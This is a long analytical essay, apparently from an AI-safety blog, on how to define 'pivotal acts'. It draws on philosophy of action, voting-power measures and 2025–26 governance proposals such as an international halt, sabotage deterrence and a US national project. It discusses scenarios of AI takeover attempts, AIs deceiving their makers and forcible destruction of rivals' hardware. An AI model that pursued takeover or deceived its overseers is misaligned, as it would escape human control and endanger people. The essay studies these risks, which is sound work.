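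### Is a treaty one act?

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to count and describe actions. Miller's *Intentions and Consequences* (1975) tries to state the problem precisely and offers only a partial solution. The people debating pivotal acts did not draw on this literature, so this section applies ideas that philosophers developed for other purposes.

Suppose a president signs the treaty that sets up the inspections. By moving a pen, the president writes a name, commits the country and brings the treaty into force. Donald Davidson would have counted one action, described in four ways. Alvin Goldman would have counted four, because moving a pen and committing a country are different things to do, even though the president did one by doing the other. We can also describe an action narrowly or stretch the description to include its effects, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion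 effect. For example, we can say that the president moved a pen or that the president ended the danger from AI.

Even so, the signing and the enforcement are separate acts by different people, such as the president and an inspector who enters a data centre nine years later. Davidson's single action includes only what the president did, and Goldman's method produces even more actions. The accordion effect lets us credit the president with the result, but this seems strained when thousands of people had to keep choosing to do their jobs. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we usually stop tracing a result back to whoever acted earlier when another person makes a free and deliberate choice.

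The treaty could still be a group's act. Critch treats a company or a state as a single agent even though thousands of people work for it, so he can't exclude the treaty's members merely because there are many of them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. Majority voting does not guarantee this consistency. Suppose three states have to decide whether to close a laboratory, and the treaty requires closure if the laboratory trained a banned type of system and did so after the ban began.

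| State | Was it a banned type? | Was it after the ban began? | Close the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even if every state in a group is consistent, a majority can accept each of two reasons for closing a laboratory while a majority also votes to keep it open. To act as one agent, the group needs a procedure that prevents such contradictions, such as voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows. A treaty organisation with a permanent council and such rules would probably qualify, while ten states that each inspected their own laboratories probably would not. If both arrangements stopped dangerous AI equally well, only one would count as a pivotal act under the unity condition, purely because of how the members had organised the work.

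Michael Bratman described a looser kind of unity. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, fits their own plans around the other's, and knows that the other is doing the same. They share an intention without forming a new agent. Ten states that kept a ban in this way would be acting together even without a council. Bratman was mainly thinking of small groups, so his account may not fit states very well, but it explains why the treaty seems more like one act than the companies' separate security work does.

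### Ten states and one ban

The effect criterion also causes trouble when many agents are involved. Suppose ten states can join a ban on dangerous AI, and all ten do. If enough states join, the chance of a win rises from 10% to 90%; otherwise it stays at 10%.

Suppose the ban needs all ten states. If any one had stayed out, the ban would have failed and the chance of a win would have remained at 10%. Each state therefore makes the whole 80-percentage-point difference. The ten differences add up to 800 points, although the ban raised the chance of a win by only 80.

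Suppose instead that only seven of the ten states are needed. If any one state had stayed out, the ban would still have worked with the remaining nine. No single state makes a difference, so the ten individual differences add up to zero.

If we judge each state's act separately, the fragile ban would contain ten pivotal acts and the sturdier ban would contain none, even though the sturdier ban is better because it would survive the loss of three members. To measure what the ban achieves, we have to treat the ten states' actions together and compare a world where they all act with a world where none of them does.

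Many small contributions can add up to a large change, as the eighty one-point cards do. When someone made this point on LessWrong, another commenter replied that progress in practice usually depends on a few bottlenecks, and that work on anything else is close to useless. The ban can have bottlenecks too. If two of the states make all the advanced chips, and the ban needs both of them plus any five others, each chip-making state makes an 80-point difference and each of the other eight makes none.

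The order in which states join can also matter. The seventh to join makes the whole 80-point difference, like the fortieth country whose ratification brings a treaty into force. But if none of the others would have joined without the first, the first state also makes the whole difference, even though it could later leave without doing any harm, since seven members are enough.

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik called a voter "pivotal" if adding that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. They measured each voter's power by the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal. With ten equal states, each has a tenth of the power, whether the ban needs seven members or all ten. If we divide the 80 points in the same way, each state gets credit for 8. The shares add up to 80, but no state makes an 8-point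 difference in either version of the ban.

Lionel Penrose and, later, John Banzhaf used a measure that is more helpful to a state that is still deciding. They calculated the chance that one vote changes the result. If the ban needs k members and each of the other nine states joins independently with probability p, one more state is decisive when exactly k − 1 of the others join. The probability of this is

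C(9, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(9, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 states from nine. Penrose and Banzhaf set p at 50%. The table adds two higher values and multiplies each probability by 80 points to get the expected gain from joining.

| Chance that each other state joins | Ban needs ten: chance of being decisive | Ban needs ten: expected gain | Ban needs seven: chance of being decisive | Ban needs seven: expected gain |
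|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2 points | 16.4% | 13.1 points |
| 70% | 4.0% | 3.2 points | 26.7% | 21.3 points |
| 90% | 38.7% | 31.0 points | 4.5% | 3.6 points |

So a state can have good reason to join the seven-member ban even if its joining later turns out to have made no difference. When the other states are unreliable, joining the seven-member ban is worth far more than joining the ten-member one, which will almost certainly fail anyway. When the others are likely to join, the reverse is true. Real states would not decide independently, since each would watch the others, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

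Bensinger's worry about extra actors is justified when each of them can ruin the plan, but extra actors help when they can replace one another. In the example, if each of the ten states has a 90% chance of joining, a ban that needs all ten has only a 35% chance of working, while a ban that needs seven has a 99% chance. Critch's immune system could fit either case. Emitters in neighbouring countries might replace one another, but a single country that refused to install any could shelter a rogue AI.

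### What groups do together

Derek Parfit discussed the moral side of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter individually changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill someone. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, someone may have reason to do something that helps nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do good.

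He also proposed that such a group consists of the smallest number of people who would have prevented the result if they had all acted differently. The ban needs seven of the ten states, so the smallest such group has four members, because losing four would leave only six. Any four states would do, and there are 210 ways to choose them, so the rule gives the group's size but doesn't identify its members. That may not matter much for assessing the ban, but it would be awkward for anyone trying to name the agent that performed the pivotal act.

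Parfit warned against dividing the credit equally, too. In another of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins them, an equal division credits that person with saving twenty lives, even though the other four would have saved all the miners anyway. If the fifth person could instead have saved ten other people alone, comparing twenty lives with ten would wrongly favor joining the four. Similarly, a state that joins after seven others have secured the ban shouldn't think it has added 8 points. It might do more good by spending the effort on alignment research.

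Parfit wanted to know what each person ought to do, while the effect criterion only measures how much an act changes the chance of a win. Still, his first case suggests a sensible reading of the criterion, on which a set of acts can be pivotal even if no act in the set is. Each participant can still have good reason to do their part.

### The comment that saves the world

One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* posed a puzzle that tests this interpretation. Someone posts a comment on LessWrong that shifts the discussion and, through a long series of consequences, leads humanity to solve the alignment problem. The reader asked whether there was a pivotal outcome and, if so, which act was pivotal.

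The outcome was clearly pivotal, and Critch could call the whole series of events a pivotal process. The comment is harder to classify. If humanity would have lost without it, the comment made an enormous difference, and it seems to be a pivotal act under Arbital's opening definition. But so does everything else the outcome depended on, such as a friend's decision to tell the commenter about the site in the first place. As with the ban that needs all ten states, the outcome would have been different without any one of these events. There could be thousands of them, and most would look trivial.

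Arbital's later wording, about drastically increasing the probability of a win, gives a more useful answer if we estimate the probability when the comment is posted. Suppose the comment has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off such a series of events, which would raise the probability of a win by 80 percentage points. The expected gain is then 0.00008 percentage points, which is too small to count as drastic. The comment also fails the large-pool test, because at the time it is one of a great many contributions to a discussion.

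Mayer's imaginary article is also a piece of writing on the internet whose effect depends on what people do after reading it. But its effect is predictable because Mayer stipulates that anyone who reads it becomes practically unable to build a misaligned AGI by accident. The day it appeared, it would drastically raise the chance of a win, provided that accidents were the main danger and the right people read it.

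## Must it use AI, force or a prior plan?

Mayer's imaginary article would end the danger without using AI or forcing anyone to do anything, and its author might only have wanted to explain alignment clearly. Many readers would refuse to call it a pivotal act because they assume that such an act must use a powerful AI, force other people to stop, or carry out a prior plan.

### Whether the act needs AI

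AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* says Yudkowsky stressed that he meant an act involving powerful AI. It gives the example of a human attack on one AI lab, which might count in ordinary usage but not under his definition.

The definition on Arbital doesn't support this. It has no condition about AI, and the list of potential pivotal acts includes human intelligence enhancement as its own entry, separate from the tasks for a limited AI. Yudkowsky also mentions enhancement under the AI tasks, as something AI-designed nanotechnology might make possible, so he presumably saw AI as one of several routes to it. The attack on one lab would fail his test, but only because the other labs would carry on.

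In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky seems to have expected a pivotal act to need AI without making AI part of the definition. He wrote that while few actors have AGI, they must carry out a pivotal act "using an AGI powerful enough to do that". AISafety.info could find better support in this passage, but Yudkowsky would not have needed to add the quoted words if the term already meant an act done with AGI.

The term probably came to be used mostly about AI because Yudkowsky used the idea to think about which AI to build. He wrote on Arbital that the central question for people who design limited AI is which pivotal act to choose so that an AI that does it, but not certain other things, is much safer to build. Developers who let an AI run the world have to get everything people care about right, but they might need to get much less right if they only want it to build one machine. He thought this was difficult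 because most interesting tasks take general intelligence, and an AI may need a very detailed grasp of human values to pursue most interesting goals safely.

MIRI's researchers often illustrate the problem by imagining an AI that is told to produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level and then stop doing anything. The strawberries are useless, but the AI would need extraordinary biotechnology to make them, and it would have to leave the rest of the world alone while it worked. According to AISafety.info, developers who could reliably get this result without side effects could plausibly use the same AI for a pivotal act.

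The choice of act also affects what the AI has to think about. In the first MIRI conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed having an AI do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having an AI design nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He expected that the first alignment method that works, if there ever is one, would consist mostly of keeping the AI away from dangerous subjects that its task doesn't require.

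Ngo was more hopeful about an AI that only solves intellectual problems. He thought one could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo was underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with manipulating people, but he didn't rule the idea out. He thought people might be able to build a fairly shallow AI that could prove the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, if aliens promised an aligned superintelligence in return. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that Ngo was right about how far AI could go in mathematics without killing everyone. But Yudkowsky mainly doubted that theorems would help, since nobody is actually offering an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof.

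### Why Yudkowsky thinks a weak AI can't do it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts". An act is weak in this sense if the AI that performs it is passively safe, meaning too feeble to do serious harm even if its makers have aligned it badly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soon after one developer can build a lethal AGI, several others will be able to, and one of them will destroy the world unless something stops them all.
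2. A pivotal act must therefore stop them all.
3. People can't do this without AI, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them.
4. An AI that succeeds must therefore do things that its operators couldn't have worked out for themselves.
5. An AI with such abilities is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it, because methods that solve the problems people want solved also solve problems they don't.

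For the last step he used the example of a driving system. Nobody can build one that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. He concluded that any AI strong enough for a pivotal act is like a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safeguards keep working. Developers can't remove the danger through practice either. They can test a weak AI millions of times in a safe setting, but they won't get a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, if only because people would notice.

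Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts is about the world, not the meaning of "pivotal". If the word already implied a powerful AI, "pivotal weak act" would be a contradiction, and he would not have needed five steps to show that there are none. He also treated the question as open to evidence, telling Ngo that if a theorem-proving AI could perform a pivotal act, building one would immediately become the obvious thing to work on.

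Yudkowsky narrows the term in the second step of his argument, which assumes that a pivotal act works by stopping other developers. Human intelligence enhancement doesn't do that. An AI that only predicted how genes affect intelligence might well be passively safe, and it could help to produce people clever enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky would probably answer that everyone will be dead before those people grow up. That may be true, but his conclusion would then depend on how much time is left as well as on how AI works.

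The third step seems the most doubtful, because changing people's minds can also change what they are able to do. A worldwide ban that no government would consider this year might pass easily after a frightening accident, without any better technology. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point, that the United States could probably disrupt chip production without AGI. Another had become fairly optimistic about pivotal acts that don't use AI, but asked what would persuade the government to disrupt production, whether doing so would start a world war, and whether anyone would use the extra years well. The first commenter thought negotiation would be much better than force, and could work if a few decision-makers in the United States and China were convinced of the danger.

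Yudkowsky did consider using a weak AI to change people's minds. He imagined one that improved public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and said this would be cool but would not stop Facebook's lab. He is surely right that tweets would not stop it. Whether any amount of persuasion could is a political question, which the argument about red and blue cars does not address.

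In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quoted the weak-act argument approvingly but drew the opposite lesson from it. He said that the danger of getting the whole change from one source was pretty much his entire reason for not wanting anyone to attempt a pivotal act. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if nobody tries, so in *AGI Ruin* he said he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

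### How force became part of the meaning

Most of the acts on Arbital's list need no force. People could volunteer for intelligence enhancement, and the fifty researchers for uploading. Preventing all hostile superintelligences is different, and Yudkowsky's remark about acceptable collateral damage suggests he expected it to hurt someone.

Destroying GPUs became the standard example of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky had introduced it as a stand-in that he could disown, but by 2022 he was also using it to test other people's research. When someone proposed a way to align AI, he asked how it would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he reported that many clever-sounding proposals failed here. It's a reasonable test of whether a method works on very powerful systems. But it also meant that researchers kept hearing about a forced shutdown whenever they discussed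 pivotal acts, even if none of them was planning one.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch reported that dozens of people had told him the first lab with a safe AGI should shut down all the others, and that at least a dozen of them were serious. Others had said at social events that some lab should melt the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but admitted when he pressed them that they didn't really want this. He asked people to stop making such jokes because they could frighten anyone who took them literally.

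Critch's wording shows how an example of a term can become its definition. At first he limits his criticism to pivotal acts "of the form" of shutting down all other projects. By the end he is glad that the leading labs don't espouse "this 'pivotal act' philosophy". In the discussion that followed, the blogger Scott Alexander described an AI that could destroy all competing projects and then simply called it capable of a pivotal act. The context made both uses clear, but a newcomer could easily have concluded that "pivotal act" means shutting down all other projects.

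The critic who said that a pivotal act agreed by the whole world would just be regulation sees only two ways to stop people from building AGI. A majority can agree to stop and impose this on the minority, or a minority can use overwhelming power to impose it on everyone else. The critic considers "pivotal act" a nice name for the second. Someone replied that rules strict enough to stop people from training AI across networks of home computers would also seem quite authoritarian, and the critic agreed. Since the majority in this account also uses force, the critic's real objection to pivotal acts is that most people haven't consented.

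Critch's definition of force is also mainly about consent. Shutting down a project "forcibly" means violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes flooding the media with machine-written publicity until rivals have to close, even by legal means. Inspectors who confiscated chips under a treaty might not be acting forcibly in his sense, though the chips' owner would probably call it force. Adding force to the definition of a pivotal act would first require choosing between these meanings.

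Yudkowsky wrote that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme. This may explain why force seems essential, but an act can be extreme without being forcible. For example, a programme to create exceptionally intelligent children by altering embryos would horrify many voters even if every parent had volunteered.

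### The harm in planning one

Critch worried less about the act than about the years a lab spends preparing for it. He argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that a lab that intends to shut down all its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions notice this and become reluctant to cooperate. As the lab grows, its staff know one another less well and start to suspect newcomers with conventional opinions of being disloyal. If the lab gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the lab down or defend themselves, and may act rashly.

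The plan also affects rival developers, who learn from departing employees that someone intends to destroy their work. They may also fear that the attack will go wrong and injure them. This gives them a strong reason to get AGI first and to take more risks to do so. Critch later added that the head of such a lab would have little reason to trust its staff, because an employee willing to override other companies' rights for the greater good might secretly take a copy of the AGI and use it against the boss.

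Critch thought people arrived at such plans through a faulty argument. They reason that AGI could kill everyone, that another project will eventually build an unsafe one if the first group to build AGI allows it, and that this group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepted the premises but wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". This small change greatly weakens the argument, because governments and other institutions could stop unsafe projects.

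This is why Critch accepted emergency powers to disable hardware but did not want AGI developers to plan them. Many countries similarly arm the police but not private companies that feel threatened by their competitors. Having an AGI carry out or even design the shutdown would add another risk, since the AGI might be deceiving its makers. Yudkowsky doubted that Critch's emergency powers would work, but said he would talk about pivotal acts differently if they did.

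None of this affects what the term means, because an act can be pivotal even if planning it does harm. A lab might have a 5% chance of becoming able to perform an act that would raise the chance of a win by 40 percentage points. The plan then adds at most 2 points on average. If the plan also makes everyone race, which lowers the chance of a win by 3 points, the lab should not have made it. But if the lab becomes able to act anyway, the act would still add 40 points.

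Critch gave no examples of labs that had suffered in these ways, and he presented the hiring troubles as a prediction. The prediction is plausible, although a lab that is far ahead may frighten its rivals whatever it intends. Wentworth objected that drawbacks alone can't settle the matter, since he thought getting governments to act was much less likely to work. In a later review at the end of the post, he conceded that he should lose some credit for that forecast, because governments had moved slightly closer over the past year to stopping work on making AI more capable, though there was still no ban and he didn't expect one.

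Replying to Critch's post, Alexander agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is probably a bad idea. But he suggested a norm for the rare case where good people happen to end up with an AI that could do it: they should take the opportunity, even though they hadn't planned to. They could infer from their position that other developers are probably close behind, that AI has improved very fast, and that existing regulation has failed, since it didn't stop them. The last inference is a bit hasty, because rules that let a careful lab through might still stop a reckless one.

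Alexander didn't think his norm would speed up the race. He argued that bad people who want power will ignore it, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good team to act first. This is probably too optimistic about how much such teams trust each other. Another commenter observed that each developer's belief that the others will get it wrong already seems to drive the present race. Rivals who know that a lab follows Alexander's norm also have much the same reason to fear that lab as they would if it had a plan.

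Another commenter thought labs should consider the option earlier and more seriously than Alexander did, arguing that refusing to think about it means giving up in advance on every future in which the first AGI is very powerful. The commenter compared this to nuclear weapons, which forced governments to adopt a strategy that would once have sounded insane, and said the responsible course then was to analyse that strategy openly.

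Alexander admitted that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, but he thought an ordinary comparison of risks could handle this. Say the AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned now, and six more months of work would cut this to 10%. If a misaligned AI kills everyone and an aligned one ends the danger, acting now gives humanity a 70% chance. If r is the chance that a rival destroys the world during those six months, waiting gives

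(1 − r) × 90%

Waiting is better if r is below about 22%. But a team that wrongly estimated its present risk at 15% would wait only if it thought r was below about 6%.

Alexander asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this calculation. One reason is the pressure Critch described to act before competitors can. Another, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, is that only one team has to get it wrong. If five teams can act, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the time has come, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

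### Whether a small group may decide

Even a team that had calculated perfectly would be deciding for billions of people who had not asked it to. Nate Soares of MIRI thought such a team should end the danger but let everyone else decide what the future should look like. To show why the team should not decide more, he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent two thousand years ago.

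Soares was fairly confident that such a group would hand over power. He argued that anyone who solves alignment well enough to end the danger has shown unusual competence and sanity, and is more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own opinions. He added that all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid doing so. This isn't very reassuring, because the group that gets there first may have won by being fast, and it may take orders from the head of a company or a government. Soares also expected the group to have plenty of time once the danger was over, but Cederborg's scenarios cast doubt on that.

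His distinction still gives a useful limit. One commenter thought that if people ever have to perform pivotal acts, they should keep them narrow and leave the political system alone except where it affects AI safety. The commenter feared that anyone with the power to change the world would be extremely tempted to make it fit their own politics.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require legitimacy, so an outrageous seizure of power could count if it turned out well enough. But legitimacy can affect whether the act works. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he could not see any current owner of a big AI lab, or its government, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine the head of a lab setting up a closed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Another participant doubted that such a pact would last, because Singapore would face enormous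 pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property, and larger countries would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team. An act that most of the world regards as a crime may therefore improve the chance of a win less than the same act done with permission.

### Acts that nobody planned

A pivotal act need not be intentional. A reader of Mayer described a case in which an AI tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing tens of thousands to millions of people. Alarmed, the major powers ban all further AI development and are willing to enforce the ban with military force. The reader used the case to show that durably changing a great many minds could be enough for a pivotal act, and stressed that nobody should try to bring such an event about.

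The AI in this story acted deliberately, but it wanted the opposite of a ban. On Davidson's view, the failed takeover was still an action, because the AI intended it under another description. If the ban saves humanity, the takeover attempt made a large positive difference, so it would be a pivotal act by Arbital's opening definition, strange as that sounds. Yudkowsky doesn't require intention for harmful events either. One of his examples of an existential catastrophe begins with a very detailed scan of a human brain, which reveals how the brain works and quickly leads to a misaligned AI, although the people doing the scan presumably didn't intend this.

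The answer is different under the wording about probability. If humanity has a 10% chance of a win and the AI's attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding, starting the attempt lowers humanity's chance to 6%, even if a failure would raise it to 60%.

Commercial work on alignment is another example. Kulveit expected companies to do some of it to improve their products, and guessed in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that Bensinger would not call it deliberate. The engineers would, however, intend to make their AI do what customers ask. If one of them found a method that also worked on superintelligence, the discovery could raise the chance of a win enormously, and it would be odd not to call it "pivotal" because the engineer had been trying to improve a product.

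People may also be unable to tell in advance that an act will be pivotal, as a commenter pointed out to Cederborg. The engineer's method might have looked like many others until somebody tested it. A historian can still call the discovery pivotal afterwards, but a lab or government deciding what to do next can't choose an act for an effect that nobody can predict. It has to rely on the probabilities it can estimate at the time.

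## How the definitions sort proposals of 2025 and 2026

Governments and AI companies have to choose between plans with clear aims. In 2025 and 2026, people argued for a worldwide halt, a temporary slowdown, mutual threats of sabotage, and having AI do the alignment research. Some wanted the United States to race far ahead of everyone else, and several AI companies signed voluntary promises at the White House. Whether any of these would be a pivotal act depends partly on the definition and partly on facts that are still unsettled.

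Arbital's definition is the broadest because its only condition is the effect. Adding the unity condition gives roughly Critch's definition, and adding suddenness as well gives the picture many readers take from the example of melting every GPU. A definition could also add suddenness without unity. It would then include a coalition that shut down every dangerous project in one afternoon, but not a treaty that took ten years to do so. To apply these conditions consistently, we can treat a state or a company as one agent, as Critch does, and judge suddenness by the whole plan, since every long project has a short last step.

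All four definitions require a large effect, which has to be measured against a baseline. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, offers a rough baseline in its "Light-Touch" scenario, a world much like that of May 2025 in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. The paper compares this scenario with three alternatives and rates the level of each main danger in all four. One of these dangers is lock-in, which means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers.

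| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |

These ratings are the judgements of the two researchers, who speak for their team rather than for MIRI as a whole. Someone who thought alignment was easy would fill in the first column differently. By these ratings, only the halt improves on Light-Touch without making anything worse.

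### An enforced international halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. They hope officials who doubt the extinction argument will support it anyway, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists. If governments did use it, they would deal with any immediate emergency, pause AI development for months or years, and then keep up a moratorium that might last decades.

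In November 2025 the same team proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

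The limit on training would probably fail without the ban on research. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 AI chips. But if better algorithms halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous system every year, about 100 would be enough after ten years, and inspectors would have to search many more buildings. Barnett and Scher also worry that countries will learn to make their own advanced chips, which today come from a few suppliers.

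They mention the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention as partial precedents. Both are weaker precedents than they would like, because governments usually gave up something with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be enormously useful right up until governments have to stop.

The halt, then, would have a large effect only if the monitoring kept working for as long as alignment research takes and somebody used the time well. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks and mostly leave open how development would resume. Both papers acknowledge a lack of political will, which makes the halt unlikely but doesn't count against its effect. P(win | act) assumes the halt has happened, so someone who thinks the treaty is hopeless can still agree that it would be pivotal.

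Yudkowsky seems less sure on Arbital, where he lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime as a borderline case. A likely reason is that such a government may monitor the wrong things, do it badly, or collapse. He put quotation marks around "dangerous" when he wrote that the regime would monitor "dangerous" technologies, which suggests he doubted that officials would know which ones were. Preventing all hostile superintelligences, which he lists as potentially pivotal, is a result rather than an institution, so it has worked by definition. It would also leave alignment unsolved, so a world government's failure to solve alignment can't fully explain why he treats the two differently.

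On this reading, Arbital's verdict is about how well governments would carry out a halt, and a halt that stopped every dangerous project would move to the list of potential pivotal acts. It would still fail the suddenness condition. Pressing an Off Switch takes only a moment, but it stops nothing unless governments have built the switch beforehand and keep enforcing the halt afterwards.

The halt would normally fail the unity condition as well, because many states would carry it out. But Barnett and Scher name the UN Security Council, the US government or a coalition as bodies that might control the switch. The Security Council could perhaps count as one agent, because it is a standing body with its own voting rules.

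### How MIRI came to argue for treaties

In 2017 MIRI expected somebody to end the acute risk period with the help of a limited AGI, but its governance researchers now propose treaties. According to Barnett and Scher, MIRI began shifting its focus to policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Before that, in March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

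The change is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for an exception in *AGI Ruin*. He dismissed joint restraint on the grounds that it only postpones the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Scher and colleagues try to meet that exception with a treaty that would limit training to address hardware and ban research to address software.

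Others have moved in the same direction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He gave MIRI's treaty as one possible model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, might come. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Yet Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that both thought Americans should stop antagonising China if they believe the world will need a treaty.

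None of this is evidence that a treaty would work. MIRI's own technical research had largely failed by 2020, and people who lose hope in one plan tend to see another more favorably. The same history can be described in opposite ways, depending on the definition. MIRI still wants a pivotal act under Arbital's wording and has only changed its mind about which one is most feasible, while under Critch's it has given up on pivotal acts and now wants a pivotal process.

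### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to hold AI back, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Every state knows this, so none tries to gain such power. Barnett and Scher call a very similar situation Threat of Sabotage.

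Relying on rivals to disable dangerous AI projects requires far less trust than a treaty, which is its main attraction. But Barnett and Scher point out that rivals must detect and disable every such project before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. This is fairly easy while the leading projects need many thousands of chips in known places, but it may become harder. Security at the projects also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for foreign governments to get in.

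Suppose ten projects cross the line over some decades, and rivals independently have a 90% chance of stopping each one. They would have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten. If their chance of stopping each one were 99%, their chance of stopping all ten would be 90%. Supporters can fairly reply that a credible threat means fewer than ten attempts. But each act of sabotage might start a war, which is why Barnett and Scher rate that danger as high.

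So the effect is doubtful. The threats could slow AI down, but a delay helps only if someone solves alignment in the meantime, and states that expect to attack one another's laboratories will find it hard to share safety research. Barnett and Scher suggest, however, that to watch each other closely enough, the great powers might have to agree on so much monitoring that their arrangement would resemble an Off Switch. In that case the threats might have helped bring about the treaty.

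Deterrence also fits the word "act" poorly, because when it works nothing happens. It fails both added conditions, timing and unity, because it involves no sudden event and the states work against each other.

A government that wrecked a rival's data centres overnight would pass the tests of timing and unity, because it would have acted suddenly and alone. The attack would probably have the smallest effect of anything compared here except the voluntary promises, since the rival would rebuild with better security, but it would still look like a pivotal act to many people.

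### One country far ahead

In Barnett and Scher's US National Project, the American government takes over the leading AI work, or at least becomes heavily involved, and races to build superintelligence first. If the superintelligence does what its developers intend, the government uses it to gain a decisive advantage over all other countries. It can then shut down competing projects and perhaps force the rest of the world into an American-led order. The scenario is based on stories by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

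They list seven things the project has to get right: keeping its lead, keeping advanced AI away from terrorists, avoiding a war, overcoming any hardware or software limits, avoiding building a misaligned AI, turning better AI into real power over its rivals, and avoiding a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would succeed about 21% of the time. At 95% each, it would succeed about 70% of the time.

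Multiplying probabilities like this can easily make a plan look worse than it is. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages, give each a middling probability, and forget that a project that has passed the first few is probably good enough to pass the next. Some failures on the list are also harmless. For example, if the project never gets past the limits of its hardware, nobody builds a superintelligence that could kill people.

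What counts as the act matters more here than anywhere else. If it is the decision to start the project, the estimate has to include all the ways of losing. Barnett and Scher rate the project as having a lower risk of misuse than Light-Touch but a higher risk of war and harmful lock-in, and they rate the risk of losing control to AI as high in both. If the act is the moment when the government uses an aligned superintelligence to stop everyone else, nearly all the danger is past, and the effect on the chance of a win could be enormous. A harmful lock-in could still prevent a win, because humanity would have survived without securing most of the possible value.

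That last step passes every test because it is one sudden act by one government, and its effect is large if the government uses its power well. Like the GPU example, it uses AI and force. Barnett and Scher, who work for the organisation that made the term famous, call the strategy leading up to it "reckless and dangerous" and refuse to endorse it.

Barnett and Scher also imagine that the project's leaders might notice how dangerous further AI development has become and switch to halting it worldwide. In Critch's terms, the halt would be a pivotal act if the United States imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if countries negotiated it. Barnett and Scher think a negotiated halt carries less risk of authoritarian rule, and Critch would presumably agree.

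### AI that does alignment research

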